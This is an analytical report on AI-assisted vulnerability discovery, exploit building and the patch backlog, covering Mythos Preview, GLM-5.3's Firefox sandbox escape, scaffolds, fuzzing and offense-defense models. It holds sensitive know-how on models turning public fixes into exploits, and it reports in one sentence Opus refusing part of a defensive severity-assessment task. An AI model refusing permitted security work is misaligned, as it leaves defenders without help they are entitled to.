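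Fort then scanned the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, with GPT-5.4 nano, then the cheapest model OpenAI sold, without directing it to particular parts of the code. After ten hours it had produced hundreds of findings, far too many to trust, so Fort ranked them by confidence and reviewed the top 30 or 40 with coding assistants. Some were real bugs. When he wrote, a FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed one and was committing a repair, and the security team was investigating a memory error that seemed to be 26 years old. The whole weekend, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

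That is impressive for the price, but Mythos Preview found much more. Anthropic says it ran its model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and got several dozen findings besides the famous one. Fort also reports that no model in his test could find some of the flaws AISLE had previously discovered in OpenSSL, and he expects his scanner to miss many of the more complicated logic errors that AISLE has found. Those flaws are the ones in his data that small models are most likely to miss at any budget. AISLE had already found them, though, with a more elaborate system and models available in 2025.

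AISLE's full system seems to keep up well with Anthropic. By AISLE's own count of public records, the two companies each got credit for three catalogued FreeBSD flaws in the same release cycle, though both may have had others that were still private.

Fort thinks newer models' main advantage is in building exploits. The small models he tested could reason about whether the FreeBSD flaw was dangerous, but none reproduced the method Mythos Preview used to build a working exploit. Several suggested other methods, which he did not test. He argues that building exploits matters less for defenders, who more often need to find and fix flaws. PHP is a counterexample, because its maintainers treated the old fault as urgent only after Calif had proved it exploitable.

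### Better scaffolds for existing models

Niels Provos, a security engineer who has worked at Google and Stripe, added the faulty code to OpenBSD himself in November 1998. He wanted to know whether ordinary commercial models could find the flaw with a good enough scaffold. He describes his scaffold, IronCurtain, in a post republished by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. IronCurtain is free and open source.

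One agent in IronCurtain directs the work but never reads the code. It reads a journal of what the other agents have tried and decides which of them should work next. Each agent starts fresh and catches up from the journal, so a long investigation doesn't exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once. The other agents read the code to form a guess, try to confirm it with a small test program, and use a complete virtual machine only for the final proof.

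Provos tested the scaffold on the OpenBSD flaw by pointing it at the old code. The first version, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the bug but didn't prove it. He then steered Claude Opus 4.6 by hand until it produced a test that crashed the system. Because this was a re-enactment by the person who knew the code best, it shows little about whether an open search would have found the flaw.

Provos's later runs are better evidence. After he improved the instructions and the journal, the scaffold found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects that had been fuzzed and reviewed for years. He chose the projects but did not tell the models where to look. One run used the open-weight model GLM-5.1 and found an 18-year-old error in a library that many internet-facing systems use. He needed a stronger model, Opus 4.7, to judge how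 serious the error was, and Opus refused part of that work.

A search of a medium-sized code base cost about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. GLM-5.1 used nearly three times as many tokens to reach similar results, at about Sonnet's price. A smaller Qwen model could not run the workflow. Provos concludes that the model still has to be good enough, but that models anyone can download now are.

Scaffolds also mattered in other comparisons, though these vary in what they control. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo tested open-weight models on a set of targets he chose. GLM-5.1 matched Claude Opus throughout, although it has the same base model as the weaker GLM-5. The others trailed Opus on the harder targets, and a good scaffold closed most of the gap. These results support defenders who expect to get more from existing models, but a halt would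 also stop post-training. Because Iozzo chose the targets, his results are better evidence of how the models compare than of how much they would find in a large, unfamiliar program.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested how well AI tools find a common flaw in web applications, in which changing an identifier in a request reveals another customer's record. It scored each tool by F1, a measure from 0 to 100% that rewards finding real flaws and penalises false alarms. *We have Mythos at Home* (Semgrep, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 with a plain prompt scored 39% and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scored 32%. Semgrep's own scaffolded product scored between 53% and 61%, so its lead over either was at least 14 points, twice the gap between the other two. However, Semgrep built both the test and the winning product, which was designed for this kind of work.

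SRLabs, a security consultancy, compared a small Qwen model running on a Mac laptop with Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 on a financial application and a voting application. With the right scaffold, the Qwen model produced about as many findings as the other two, some of them unique. A similar number of findings doesn't mean a similar number of real flaws, as Fort's hundreds of FreeBSD candidates illustrate. Still, the result is useful to companies that won't send their source code to an outside service.

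### Fuzzing and the AI Cyber Challenge

Defenders also have tools that predate these models. Google started OSS-Fuzz in December 2016, and the project took about eight and a half years to find its 13,000 vulnerabilities. It is still the largest record of automated flaw-finding in open-source software, and a training halt would not affect it.

Fuzzers can only test code that their fuzz targets exercise, and AI models can help them reach more of it. Fuzz targets are small programs that pass generated input to a particular part of the software, and people used to write them by hand. In November 2024, Google reported that it had found 26 new vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects using fuzz targets written by AI. One, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades. The models that wrote those targets were far weaker than today's, so most of the benefit came from combining a modest model with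 a mature tool.

The US defence research agency DARPA tested the combination on a larger scale. In its AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA's organisers planted most of the flaws, and some tasks narrowed the search by giving the system a recent code change to examine. At the semi-final in August 2024, the systems found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15. At the final in August 2025, they found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. The models improved during that year, but the teams' scaffolds also improved and their budgets grew. As with Firefox, the results don't show how much each of the three contributed.

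A later comparison is better because it kept the tool the same and changed only the model. It used Gondar, a fuzzing tool from Team Atlanta, which won the challenge. Gondar has a model read the code and write well-structured inputs for the fuzzer. According to FriendliAI, the tool found 41 vulnerabilities with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35 with the open-weight GLM-5, while fuzzing alone found 8. The run with GLM-5 cost $392, compared with at least $2,400 for the closed models and $3,264 for fuzzing alone. FriendliAI sells access to GLM-5, so it had reason to publicise the result. With either model, the tool found more than four times as many vulnerabilities as fuzzing alone, and the choice between the two models changed the total by about a sixth.

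GLM-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both well below today's best models, so this comparison doesn't rule out a jump like the one in Firefox. It does suggest that a halt would be less harmful for software that nobody has yet searched with any model, because the first competent search brings most of the benefit.

### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox sandbox

Epoch AI's Firefox exploits are further evidence about a program that defenders had already searched hard. The public fixes showed GLM-5.3 where the flawed code was, but the model had to identify which code changes were security fixes and which of the repaired flaws it could exploit.

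The public fixes were not enough to reach the victim's files, because the attack also had to escape the sandbox. iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that the model found an unpublished flaw that allowed the escape, and found it again for each of the six releases between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit took between 12 and 48 hours. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

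TecnoAndroid's *Firefox violato da un'IA cinese open con appena 1.000 euro* reports instead that the model did not use a completely unknown flaw. iXBT's version is more believable, because Epoch AI would have had no reason to notify Mozilla about a flaw Mozilla had already publicly fixed. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* also reports that Epoch AI notified Mozilla, and that the researchers had prepared the test environment and conditions in advance.

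If iXBT is right, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 found a sandbox escape in Firefox about six months after Mozilla's engineers began searching for that kind of flaw with closed models. A defender could have found it for about $1,000. The model found the flaw every time, so it was probably one of the easier ones for it to find, and anyone else running the model on Firefox in October had a fair chance of finding it.

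Epoch AI spent around $100,000 trying the same approach on Chrome, but it failed. GLM-5.3 may be unable to find Chrome's remaining flaws, or it may need a different scaffold or a larger budget. Epoch AI warns that a better model might succeed.

Zhipu makes much larger claims for the model. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* reports that the company counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. If maintainers confirmed that count, it would be strong evidence of what defenders could do with a model they can keep running during a halt, but curl's experience suggests that they would confirm fewer.

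### The missing experiment

None of these studies runs one model repeatedly over the same unchanged code base until the model finds nothing new. Without that test, nobody can tell whether a newer model found a flaw because the older one couldn't or because the older one wasn't run for long enough. Mozilla says its engineers have not found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, and the 81 new flaws OpenAI found there in November support this. Either explanation could account for each of those flaws.

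The full experiment would be expensive on a browser but manageable on a library. Researchers would fix the code version, model and scaffold, and record how many new flaws each run finds. Once the runs stopped finding new flaws, they would give the same code and scaffold to a newer model. Any additional flaws it found would be ones that defenders would miss under a halt. The records would also show how quickly the cost of finding each further flaw rises, which affects how long attackers can keep finding them.

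A cheaper version needs only two runs and an old method from wildlife biology, where researchers estimate a population by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If the first run finds a flaws, the second finds b, and c appear in both, the model could probably find about ab/c in total. For example, if each run finds 40 flaws and 20 appear in both, the model could probably find about 80, of which the runs have found 60. The estimate is usually too low because both runs tend to find the easy flaws, but it would still be better than just counting the flaws found.

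Companies that scan code at scale probably already have the data to do this. Anthropic, for example, could check how often separate runs found the same flaw in its thousand runs over OpenBSD. The most informative test of the disarmament claim is still for Mozilla to give Opus 4.6 enough runs on the code it had before April and count how many of the 271 flaws it finds. If it found 200, Firefox would mainly have lost time and money from a halt in February, but if it found 40, defenders would have been right to want the next model.

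## Are the flaws fixed before attackers use them?

Finding a flaw protects users only once the repaired version is running on their machines. Work can stall at any stage from confirming the flaw to installing the fix, and in 2026 most of the delay has come from waiting for people to act.

### Confirming a report

OpenSSL, the encryption library, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, just over 400 vulnerability reports arrived in the past twelve months, and 43 led to a published vulnerability record. An engineer still had to read and answer the rest, and it is often harder to show that a bug can't be exploited than to show that it can.

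Reports to the Linux kernel's private security list have grown even faster. Tarreau, the HAProxy maintainer, gives the figures in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted. About two years ago the list got two or three reports a week, then perhaps ten a week, mostly junk. Since the start of 2026 it has received five to ten a day. Most of these are correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

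In May, the kernel's creator, Linus Torvalds, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes his explanation that different people find the same things with the same tools. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the kernel's documentation now includes a warning that several researchers tend to find the same bugs with AI at once, "often on the same day". Each duplicate report takes up a maintainer's time without removing another flaw. Torvalds asks people who use AI tools to read the documentation and write a patch as well.

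Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says that assessing one report to curl takes hours to days. Reports rarely include a fix, but once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. On 24 October Stenberg wrote that curl had been getting about ten new reports a day and had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting. To save maintainers' time, his team decided to stop embargoing flaws of low and medium severity and handle them in public, keeping only the more serious ones private.

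Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, thinks the hard part is now working out which of a model's findings are real, and that attackers probably have the same problem (*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, 2026). But an attacker who wants to get into one server can stop at the first finding that works, while a maintainer has to go through all of them.

### Repair and release

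A finished fix can also wait for a release. Under OpenSSL's *Security Policy*, a high-severity flaw triggers new releases of all supported versions, and the project aims to keep the flaw private for no more than a month. The fix for a moderate flaw generally waits for the next release, which is scheduled so that it can include several such fixes. This lets operators update less often, but it leaves flaws unpatched for longer.

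According to an OpenSSL advisory posted to Openwall, one person reported a flaw on 27 July, and two others reported it on 1 and 16 August. OpenSSL published the fix on 25 August, 29 days after the first report, in new releases for three versions of the library.

Developers sometimes add a fix to the main branch, where they prepare the next version, but not to the version people are using. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses Nisimi's search for these omissions, which Nisimi calls backport gaps. Bressers writes that such searches used to be very hard and are now very easy. They are just as easy for attackers, who have a public description of the flaw and a released version that still contains it.

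### The backlog in figures

The best public record of the backlog comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview and used the model to scan open-source software. The May figures for serious flaws are from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the totals are from the dashboard Anthropic launched at the same time.

| Date | Flaws counted | Reported to maintainers | Known to be fixed |
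|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | High and critical severity only | 530 | 75 (14%) |
| 22 May 2026 | All severities | 1,596 | 97 (6%) |
| 2 November 2026 | All severities | 5,087 | 629 (12%) |

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low numbers. Most reports were still within the 90 days then allowed for a fix, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

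By 2 November, every report in the May count was more than five months old, so the lack of fixes can no longer be explained mainly by the reports being too recent. Even if all 629 fixes were for those first 1,596 reports, 967 reports (61%) would still have no known fix. Some of the 967 will have been fixed without an announcement, and maintainers will have decided that others weren't vulnerabilities, as curl's maintainers did with most of their reports.

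The security company Tuskira found about 25 reported flaws and 1.5 fixes a day over roughly the first nine weeks, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*. Between 22 May and 2 November, the dashboard's totals work out at about 21 reports and 3.2 fixes a day. The rate of repair roughly doubled, while the number of reported flaws without a known fix tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

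Anthropic also says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to fix on average. That average can include only fixed flaws, so we can infer little from it about those that remain unfixed.

Many findings haven't reached a maintainer yet. By November the outside security firms had confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports of confirmed findings. Duplicates explain some of the difference, but the company also says it lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed.

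Outsiders have questioned these figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds it strange that almost nothing had been patched and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the records for the security firm VulnCheck about five months into the project. The dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, but the detailed public ledger showed only 202. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. So the backlog probably contains far fewer serious flaws than Claude's ratings suggest. Garrity also found 18 flaws that projects had already fixed before Anthropic reported them.

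Large companies seem to be coping better. In June 2026, 21 organisations published about 1,500 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to Epoch AI data in The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026). Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release.

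In three weeks, Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Opus 4.7 was on general sale and weaker than Mythos Preview, so having staff and authority over the code seems to have mattered more than having the best model. The figure comes from Anthropic, though, and doesn't measure how serious the flaws were or how well they were fixed.

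### What a published fix gives away

An embargo ends in practice when the fix becomes public, even if nobody has described the flaw. Suppose a new version of a program differs from the old one only by an added check on the length of an input. Anyone who compares the two versions can see where the old program went wrong and roughly what input would trigger the mistake. Security researchers call this patch diffing. For closed-source software it means comparing two binaries, which used to take a specialist days or weeks.

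*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this work Anthropic's models could do. The open-source half of the study used 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. For each fix, the model got the source code change, Mozilla's severity rating and two builds of the engine with sanitizers, one from before the fix and one from after it. It had no internet access. It had to write an input that crashed only the old build, then turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret file the engine should not be able to reach.

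The other half used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, all fixed in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. The model got the old and new binaries, Microsoft's public symbols, decompiled code, a list of changed functions and Microsoft's short advisory, but no source code. It could run programs on a virtual machine with the old version, but only from an ordinary user's account, and it had to gain full control of the machine.

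Each model had three attempts at each task.

| Task | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash the old Firefox engine (18 fixes) | 14 | 11 |
| Build a working exploit for it | 8 | 2 |
| Crash the old Windows kernel (21 fixes) | 18 | 15 |
| Take full control of Windows | 8 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about twelve hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model usage, or about $2,000 each. Results varied widely between model generations, and Claude Opus 4.5 produced crashes for only 2 of the 18 Firefox fixes.

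Xiao and colleagues compare these times with the speed of two fairly good update systems. The Firefox fixes reached users in a release a median of 19 days after they appeared in Mozilla's public code. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet and forces a restart on day 11. They estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those devices received the update.

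The exploits fall some way short of real attacks. The Firefox tests ran the JavaScript engine without the sandbox that an attacker would also have to escape, and the Windows flaws are useful only to somebody who already has an account on the machine. The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards. They had also picked out the security fixes in advance, whereas an attacker has to spot them among many other changes. That difference offers less reassurance now that GLM-5.3 has identified the fixes itself in Epoch AI's tests. An attacker would also have to find targets, get the exploit to them and avoid detection. Anthropic tested only its own models, which it sells.

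Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview produced a crash for 13 of those 14. It also took full control of the machine through a flaw rated "unlikely". This should worry operators who put off less urgent updates, because Microsoft's ratings estimate which flaws human experts will try to exploit.

These results come from models that are no longer being trained, so a training halt would not make it safer to publish fixes. Mozilla has already responded by releasing small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

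### How soon attacks begin

Time-to-exploit is the time between a flaw becoming public and the first known attack that uses it. Some analysts count from the release of the fix, others from the publication of the flaw's entry in CVE, the public catalogue of numbered vulnerabilities. Zero-day attacks happen before either, so their time-to-exploit is negative.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites VulnCheck's count of 884 vulnerabilities whose first evidence of exploitation dated from 2025. For 28.96% of them, about 256, that evidence dated from the day the vulnerability's catalogue entry appeared or earlier. Even an operator who installed every fix that day would have been too late for some of these.

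Installing fixes faster could have helped in the other 628 or so cases, if a fix existed. The true times are probably shorter than the recorded ones, because an attack can go undetected for a while. The figures also predate Mythos Preview, so they can't show what happened once models could build exploits from fixes in hours.

Exploitation was slower in older cases. The WannaCry worm struke 59 days after Microsoft released the fix in 2017, and a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used network equipment, took about two weeks to appear in 2023. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. PHP2Shell's time-to-exploit was negative, if the attempt on Amazon's honeypot counts.

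Only about 1% of the vulnerabilities catalogued for 2025 were confirmed to have been exploited by the end of that year, according to VulnCheck data in the paper by Pesoli and colleagues. If the same share applied to Anthropic's 4,458 reported flaws without a known fix, attackers would use about 45 of them. But the 1% comes from a period when each exploit took an expert a long time to build. At $2,000 per exploit, attackers can afford to use more flaws.

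Even so, Pesoli and colleagues think cheaper exploits won't lead directly to more break-ins, because attackers take the cheapest reliable way in. In Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of cases and by abusing login details in 22%. Mandiant, which investigates a different set of incidents, put exploitation at 33% and stolen login details at 16%. If stolen passwords stay cheap, criminals have less reason to switch to exploits.

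### Who has to install the fix

A company that runs its software on its own servers has almost no patch gap, because a fix takes effect as soon as the company deploys it. The company also doesn't publish the old and new versions, so attackers can't compare them. But it still has to install fixes for the open-source code inside the service, like everyone else.

Firefox and Windows can update themselves, but users may still wait days for the update or for a restart. Large organisations often delay updates to test them, because a fix can change a program's timing, reject data that used to work or require newer versions of other components. Help Net Security reports that this testing commonly takes two to six weeks for ordinary packages and longer for embedded or regulated systems. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between the private report of a flaw and an installed fix in a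 typical enterprise. The company sells help with this problem, but a month or two to repair and release a fix, plus several weeks to test it, would account for most of that time.

Operators can shorten the wait by working out which of their machines are exposed. In Tuskira's made-up example, a critical flaw in the web server nginx seems to affect 1,200 machines. Only some have the faulty module, fewer have the feature turned on, and fewer still can be reached from the internet, which leaves three that need an emergency fix. Narrowing the list takes an accurate inventory but no new AI model. An outsider would have to probe the machines one by one to learn the same thing.

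The patch gap is longest for equipment that is hard to update. Xiao and colleagues mention industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household devices, which may run firmware that only the vendor can change or may have to stay on until scheduled maintenance. If the vendor has stopped making fixes, the gap never closes, as with unsupported PHP versions. Attackers may also learn of a flaw in an unsupported version from the fix for a supported one. A better flaw-finding model doesn't help the owners of these devices, which already have known flaws and no fix to install.

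### What each accepted flaw costs

Pesoli and colleagues set out to calculate what a finding costs a defender, using the public figures on Mythos Preview and Firefox. They split the cost of a search into generating reports (G), checking them (V), showing how much harm a flaw could do (I), preparing a fix with its tests (R), and the maintainers' review and release work (T). If a search produces N reports and a share p of them are genuine vulnerabilities, each accepted flaw costs (G + V + R + T) / (N × p). The formula omits I because not every flaw needs proof of harm.

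Pesoli and colleagues' clearest data come from Claude Opus 4.6's search of Firefox, which found 22 vulnerabilities. The search sent Mozilla 112 reports, so 19.6% were accepted, or about one in five. Nobody has published what the search cost or how long the checking took, so Pesoli and colleagues assume $5,000 to $20,000 for the search, and half an hour to two hours of checking per report at $100 to $250 an hour. Under those assumptions, checking costs between $5,600 and $56,000, so it may well cost more than running the model.

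Values from the middle of those ranges show which improvements matter. Let the search cost $10,000 and each report take one hour to check at $200 an hour. Leaving out repair and review, the cost per accepted flaw is:

| Situation | Cost per accepted flaw |
|---|---|
| 22 of 112 reports accepted | $1,473 |
| The same, but running the model is free | $1,018 |
| 44 of 112 reports accepted | $736 |

Making the model free saves less than a third, while doubling its accuracy halves the cost. Neither changes the cost of repair and review, which every genuine flaw needs. If the fix, tests and release take an engineer three hours, that adds $600 to every row.

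The same reasoning applies to Mythos Preview's thousand runs on OpenBSD. Pesoli and colleagues took Anthropic's "several dozen" findings to mean 24 to 48 and estimated that each cost at most $417 to $833, before anyone had checked it.

Pesoli and colleagues acknowledge most of the paper's limits. They had no access to the logs of these searches and assumed the hours and wages. Published searches also come mostly from rich organisations with good results to report, so failures are missing. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Bynario, a company involved in AI-assisted flaw-finding, and may gain if buyers care more about the whole process than about who has the strongest model. Still, the conclusion that the capacity to check and fix flaws is now scarcer than the capacity to find them matches what maintainers of curl, OpenSSL and the Linux kernel say. Pesoli and colleagues suggest judging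 AI tools by the number of accepted fixes per hour of a maintainer's time.

### If repair is the bottleneck

If finders report 21 flaws a day and maintainers fix three, a model that finds twice as many will lengthen the queue without getting any more fixed. On these figures, open-source projects would lose little from a halt that stopped discovery from improving. Discovery may also be slowing on its own in some projects. Reported flaws per release in wolfSSL, another encryption library, grew almost geometrically for a year, but wolfSSL (2026) now reports early signs that its tools are running out of new flaws to find.

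The argument has two weaknesses. First, flaws differ in importance, and a better model might find the worst ones. Maintainers would fix those first, so their three fixes a day would prevent more harm. Second, some organisations can fix more flaws than they do now. Mozilla's jump in fixes in April shows that its engineers had spare capacity or found some quickly once the reports were good enough. A halt would therefore hurt well-staffed vendors, whose products also have the most users, more than volunteers who already have too much to do.

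Repair capacity can also grow during a halt. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) describes several efforts from the summer of 2026. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Lightwell, which fixes open-source packages for paying companies. The Linux Foundation's Akrites is meant to give open-source projects a shared team for responding to vulnerabilities. The US government's Gold Eagle programme is supposed to collect reports centrally and speed up repairs. If these efforts work, finding flaws could become the slow stage again, and the lack of better models would start to hold defenders back.

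Members of Athena, which Chainguard runs, pool the flaws they find, and Chainguard gives them repaired versions of the software before it tells the public about the flaws. But anyone who compares a repaired version with the public one can find the flaw. Athena claims more than two dozen members, and if one of them leaked a repaired version, attackers could learn of the flaw before non-members had an update to install.

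### If better models also do the repairs

The case against a halt is stronger if the next models can reduce maintainers' work as well as find flaws. Existing models already write usable fixes. AISLE says that OpenSSL accepted the company's fixes for half of the flaws AISLE found there. The automated systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge used much weaker models than today's and repaired most of the planted flaws they found.

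Curl's maintainers spend the least time writing fixes and far longer deciding whether a report describes a vulnerability. Stenberg thinks AI is still weak at understanding the context needed for that decision, and Claude's inflated severity ratings also suggest this weakness. A more capable model could help most here, because one that judged reports as well as an experienced maintainer would remove most of the queue. A training halt would prevent that improvement, and better scaffolds around today's models might recover only part of it.

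Agents could also speed up testing by running checks day and night. Much of the two to six weeks that companies spend on a new version goes into checking that nothing else has broken. Existing models can probably do a good deal of this work, since a failed test gives them a clear signal. It is harder when no test exists and somebody has to know how customers use the product.

Releasing fixes without human review is a bigger step. A company that runs its own service can let an agent deploy a fix to a few servers, watch for errors and undo the change within minutes, but the maintainers of a library with billions of installations can't take back a bad release. Curl's maintainers have caught one proposed fix that would have introduced a flaw. How soon projects let models release fixes without review will depend on the models' error rate over thousands of fixes, which a more capable model should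 lower, and on who is responsible for mistakes.

Nobody has yet measured how much time a new generation of models saves the people who review and release fixes. Pesoli and colleagues recommend that AI companies publish the hours spent on checking and review in each campaign. If Mozilla's engineers spent half as long on each report from Mythos Preview as on each from Opus 4.6, a halt to new models would hurt defenders far more than one would expect from the backlog.

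## With the same models on both sides, who pulls ahead?

Slow repairs hurt users only if attackers find the same flaws before the fix arrives, so the harm depends heavily on how fast each side searches. Theorists studied this race long before AI models could join it, and much of their work assumes that both sides have the same tools.

### When searching gets easier for everyone

In May 2002 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proved a theorem about whether publishing source code helps attackers or defenders more. His paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, notes that testers tend to find frequent bugs first. After ten minutes they might find a bug that shows up about every ten minutes, and after a million hours they should have found nearly all the bugs that appear more often than once in a million hours. A large program tested for t hours therefore still fails at a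 rate of roughly K/t, where K depends on the code's initial quality.

If searching becomes λ times harder for everybody, for instance because the source code is no longer public, the defenders' t hours of testing accomplish only as much as t/λ hours did before, so they leave more bugs behind. But an attacker also accomplishes only 1/λ as much per hour. The two effects cancel, so the attacker's chance of finding a bug in the next hour is still K/t. By the same argument, the chance stays at K/t when a new AI model makes searching easier for both sides.

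Anderson (2005) recalls in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that the theorem caused "consternation in some circles" because some readers took it as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. He meant it as a baseline in which the two sides tie under ideal conditions, so anyone who thinks one side is ahead should be able to identify what breaks the tie.

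A sudden change of tools is one thing that breaks the theorem's result. The theorem compares programs that defenders have tested with the same tools attackers use, but when a new AI model arrives, all earlier testing was done with weaker tools. If the new model is four times as productive, attackers immediately find flaws four times as fast. By Anderson's formula, that rate returns to its old level only after defenders have tested with the new model for three quarters as many hours as they spent on all their earlier testing. A head start gives defenders time to do some of that testing.

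The number of rare bugs also matters. If a program has a million bugs, and each takes a billion hours of testing to find on average, an attacker who needs only one will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only 0.1%.

Defenders' lead also depends on how quickly vendors fix the bugs they know about. IBM used to fix a bug in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported it. Anderson's group gave another vendor nine months' notice of a flaw, and the vendor spent all nine arguing about which department was to blame.

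Anderson also doubted that inside access helps much in the long run. Even if source code made each tester 100 times as effective, a few dozen employees would soon contribute less than tens of thousands of outsiders trying a test version. Those outsiders help the vendor by reporting what they find, but an attacker can now rent thousands of AI agents and report nothing. The insiders' advantage therefore looks less secure against a rich opponent than against a poor one.

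### Each further flaw costs more

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied what happens when the same fuzzer runs on more machines. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They simulated thousands of machines by compressing the timeline of long runs, so that six hours on one machine stood for 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly, so in practice the same speedup would take more machines.

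Twice as many machines found the same flaws in half the time. Finding new flaws took many more machines, because each doubling added only about as many discoveries as the doubling before. This happens because some flaws are far easier to find than others. If one machine needs a day to find the easiest flaw, two days for the next, four for the one after and so on, then finding each further flaw in the same time takes about twice as many machines. The pattern breaks down if all flaws are equally easy to find, or if only one is left.

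Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines until it stops finding flaws, then uses 100 times as many machines for a month and finds and fixes five critical ones. To find another five, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 100 times the company's 2.5 million machines, or 250 million. Böhme and Falk put the chance that an attacker with twice the company's machines finds a new flaw at about 15%. That seems too low, since five flaws per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling, but the attacker still gets very little for the money.

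This helps defenders who search first and fix what they find, but it hurts those who leave the flaws unfixed, because a second searcher with the same tool can find them with little effort. By this argument, the thousands of reported flaws that open-source maintainers haven't yet fixed are the easiest for an attacker to find.

The law holds only while the tool stays the same. A fuzzing specialist who commented on the results pointed out that better ways of generating inputs can cut the computing power needed by orders of magnitude. A training halt would come closer to meeting this condition than continued progress would, although better scaffolds would still reduce the computing power both sides need. The law was also shown for fuzzers, and nobody has yet shown that AI agents follow a similar curve.

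### When both sides search harder

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses a simple model of zero-days to analyse what happens when attackers and defenders both double their efforts. A program has N flaws. In a given period, attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random. Defenders fix the flaws they find, so attackers keep only the ones defenders missed, which is an expected A × (N − D)/N zero-days.

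With ten flaws and equal effort, the attackers' expected number of zero-days rises and then falls:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days attackers can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides search a little, they mostly find different flaws, and extra searching gives attackers more zero-days. Once defenders have found most of the flaws, attackers have few left to find alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a country's border. A wall along half the border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because invaders can go around it.

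Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the period, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. When they relaxed these assumptions, they still expected more searching to favour attackers first and defenders later. Defenders do better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimised tools might cause this overlap. They seem to have been right, since strangers now often report the same flaw to one project within days of each other.

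I think the more serious problem is the assumption that a flaw found by both sides is harmless. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that their model covers a single round and can't represent changes over time. In 2026 a flaw that both sides know about can stay open for months, and the defender's knowledge of it protects nobody during that time.

The value of N is also uncertain. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, AISLE argues that the number of bugs is finite but that the software industry is nowhere near finding them all, because each new AI model makes more flaws findable. AISLE has a commercial interest in that view, but fuzzers' long record of finding new bugs in the same programs supports it. If AISLE is right, each new model in effect raises N and moves both sides back towards the part of the curve where attackers gain. Without new models, the set of findable flaws would grow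 much more slowly, and a well-staffed defender might find nearly all of them.

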